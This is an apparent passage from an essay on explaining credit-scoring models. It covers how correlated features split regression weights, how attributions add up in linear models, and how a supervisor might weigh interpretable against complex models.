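The weights show the change in log-odds for each standard deviation. Both models add 0.8 to the log-odds for someone one standard deviation above average on all three measures. Yet a reader of the first model might conclude that a high three-month average makes a borrower safer, and a reader of the second might conclude the opposite. Both readers have to add the three weights together to see the effect of utilisation. With hundreds of related features, someone has to decide which to group. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

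Summarising a readable model is still easier than explaining a black box. In a regression without interactions, when feature values are drawn independently, the attributions of related features add up exactly to the group's attribution, and anyone with the weights can check the sum. The lender doesn't have to estimate attributions by sampling or divide a joint effect among features, but it still has to choose a reference, as it does with a scorecard.

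A supervisor can approach this debate one lender at a time, by asking each to build the best interpretable model it can on its own data and show how much less accurate that model is than the complex one. If the difference is small, Rudin's case for the interpretable model is hard to rebut. If it is large, the supervisor has to weigh the difficulty of explaining the complex model against the harm to people whom the simpler model would wrongly refuse or lend too much.
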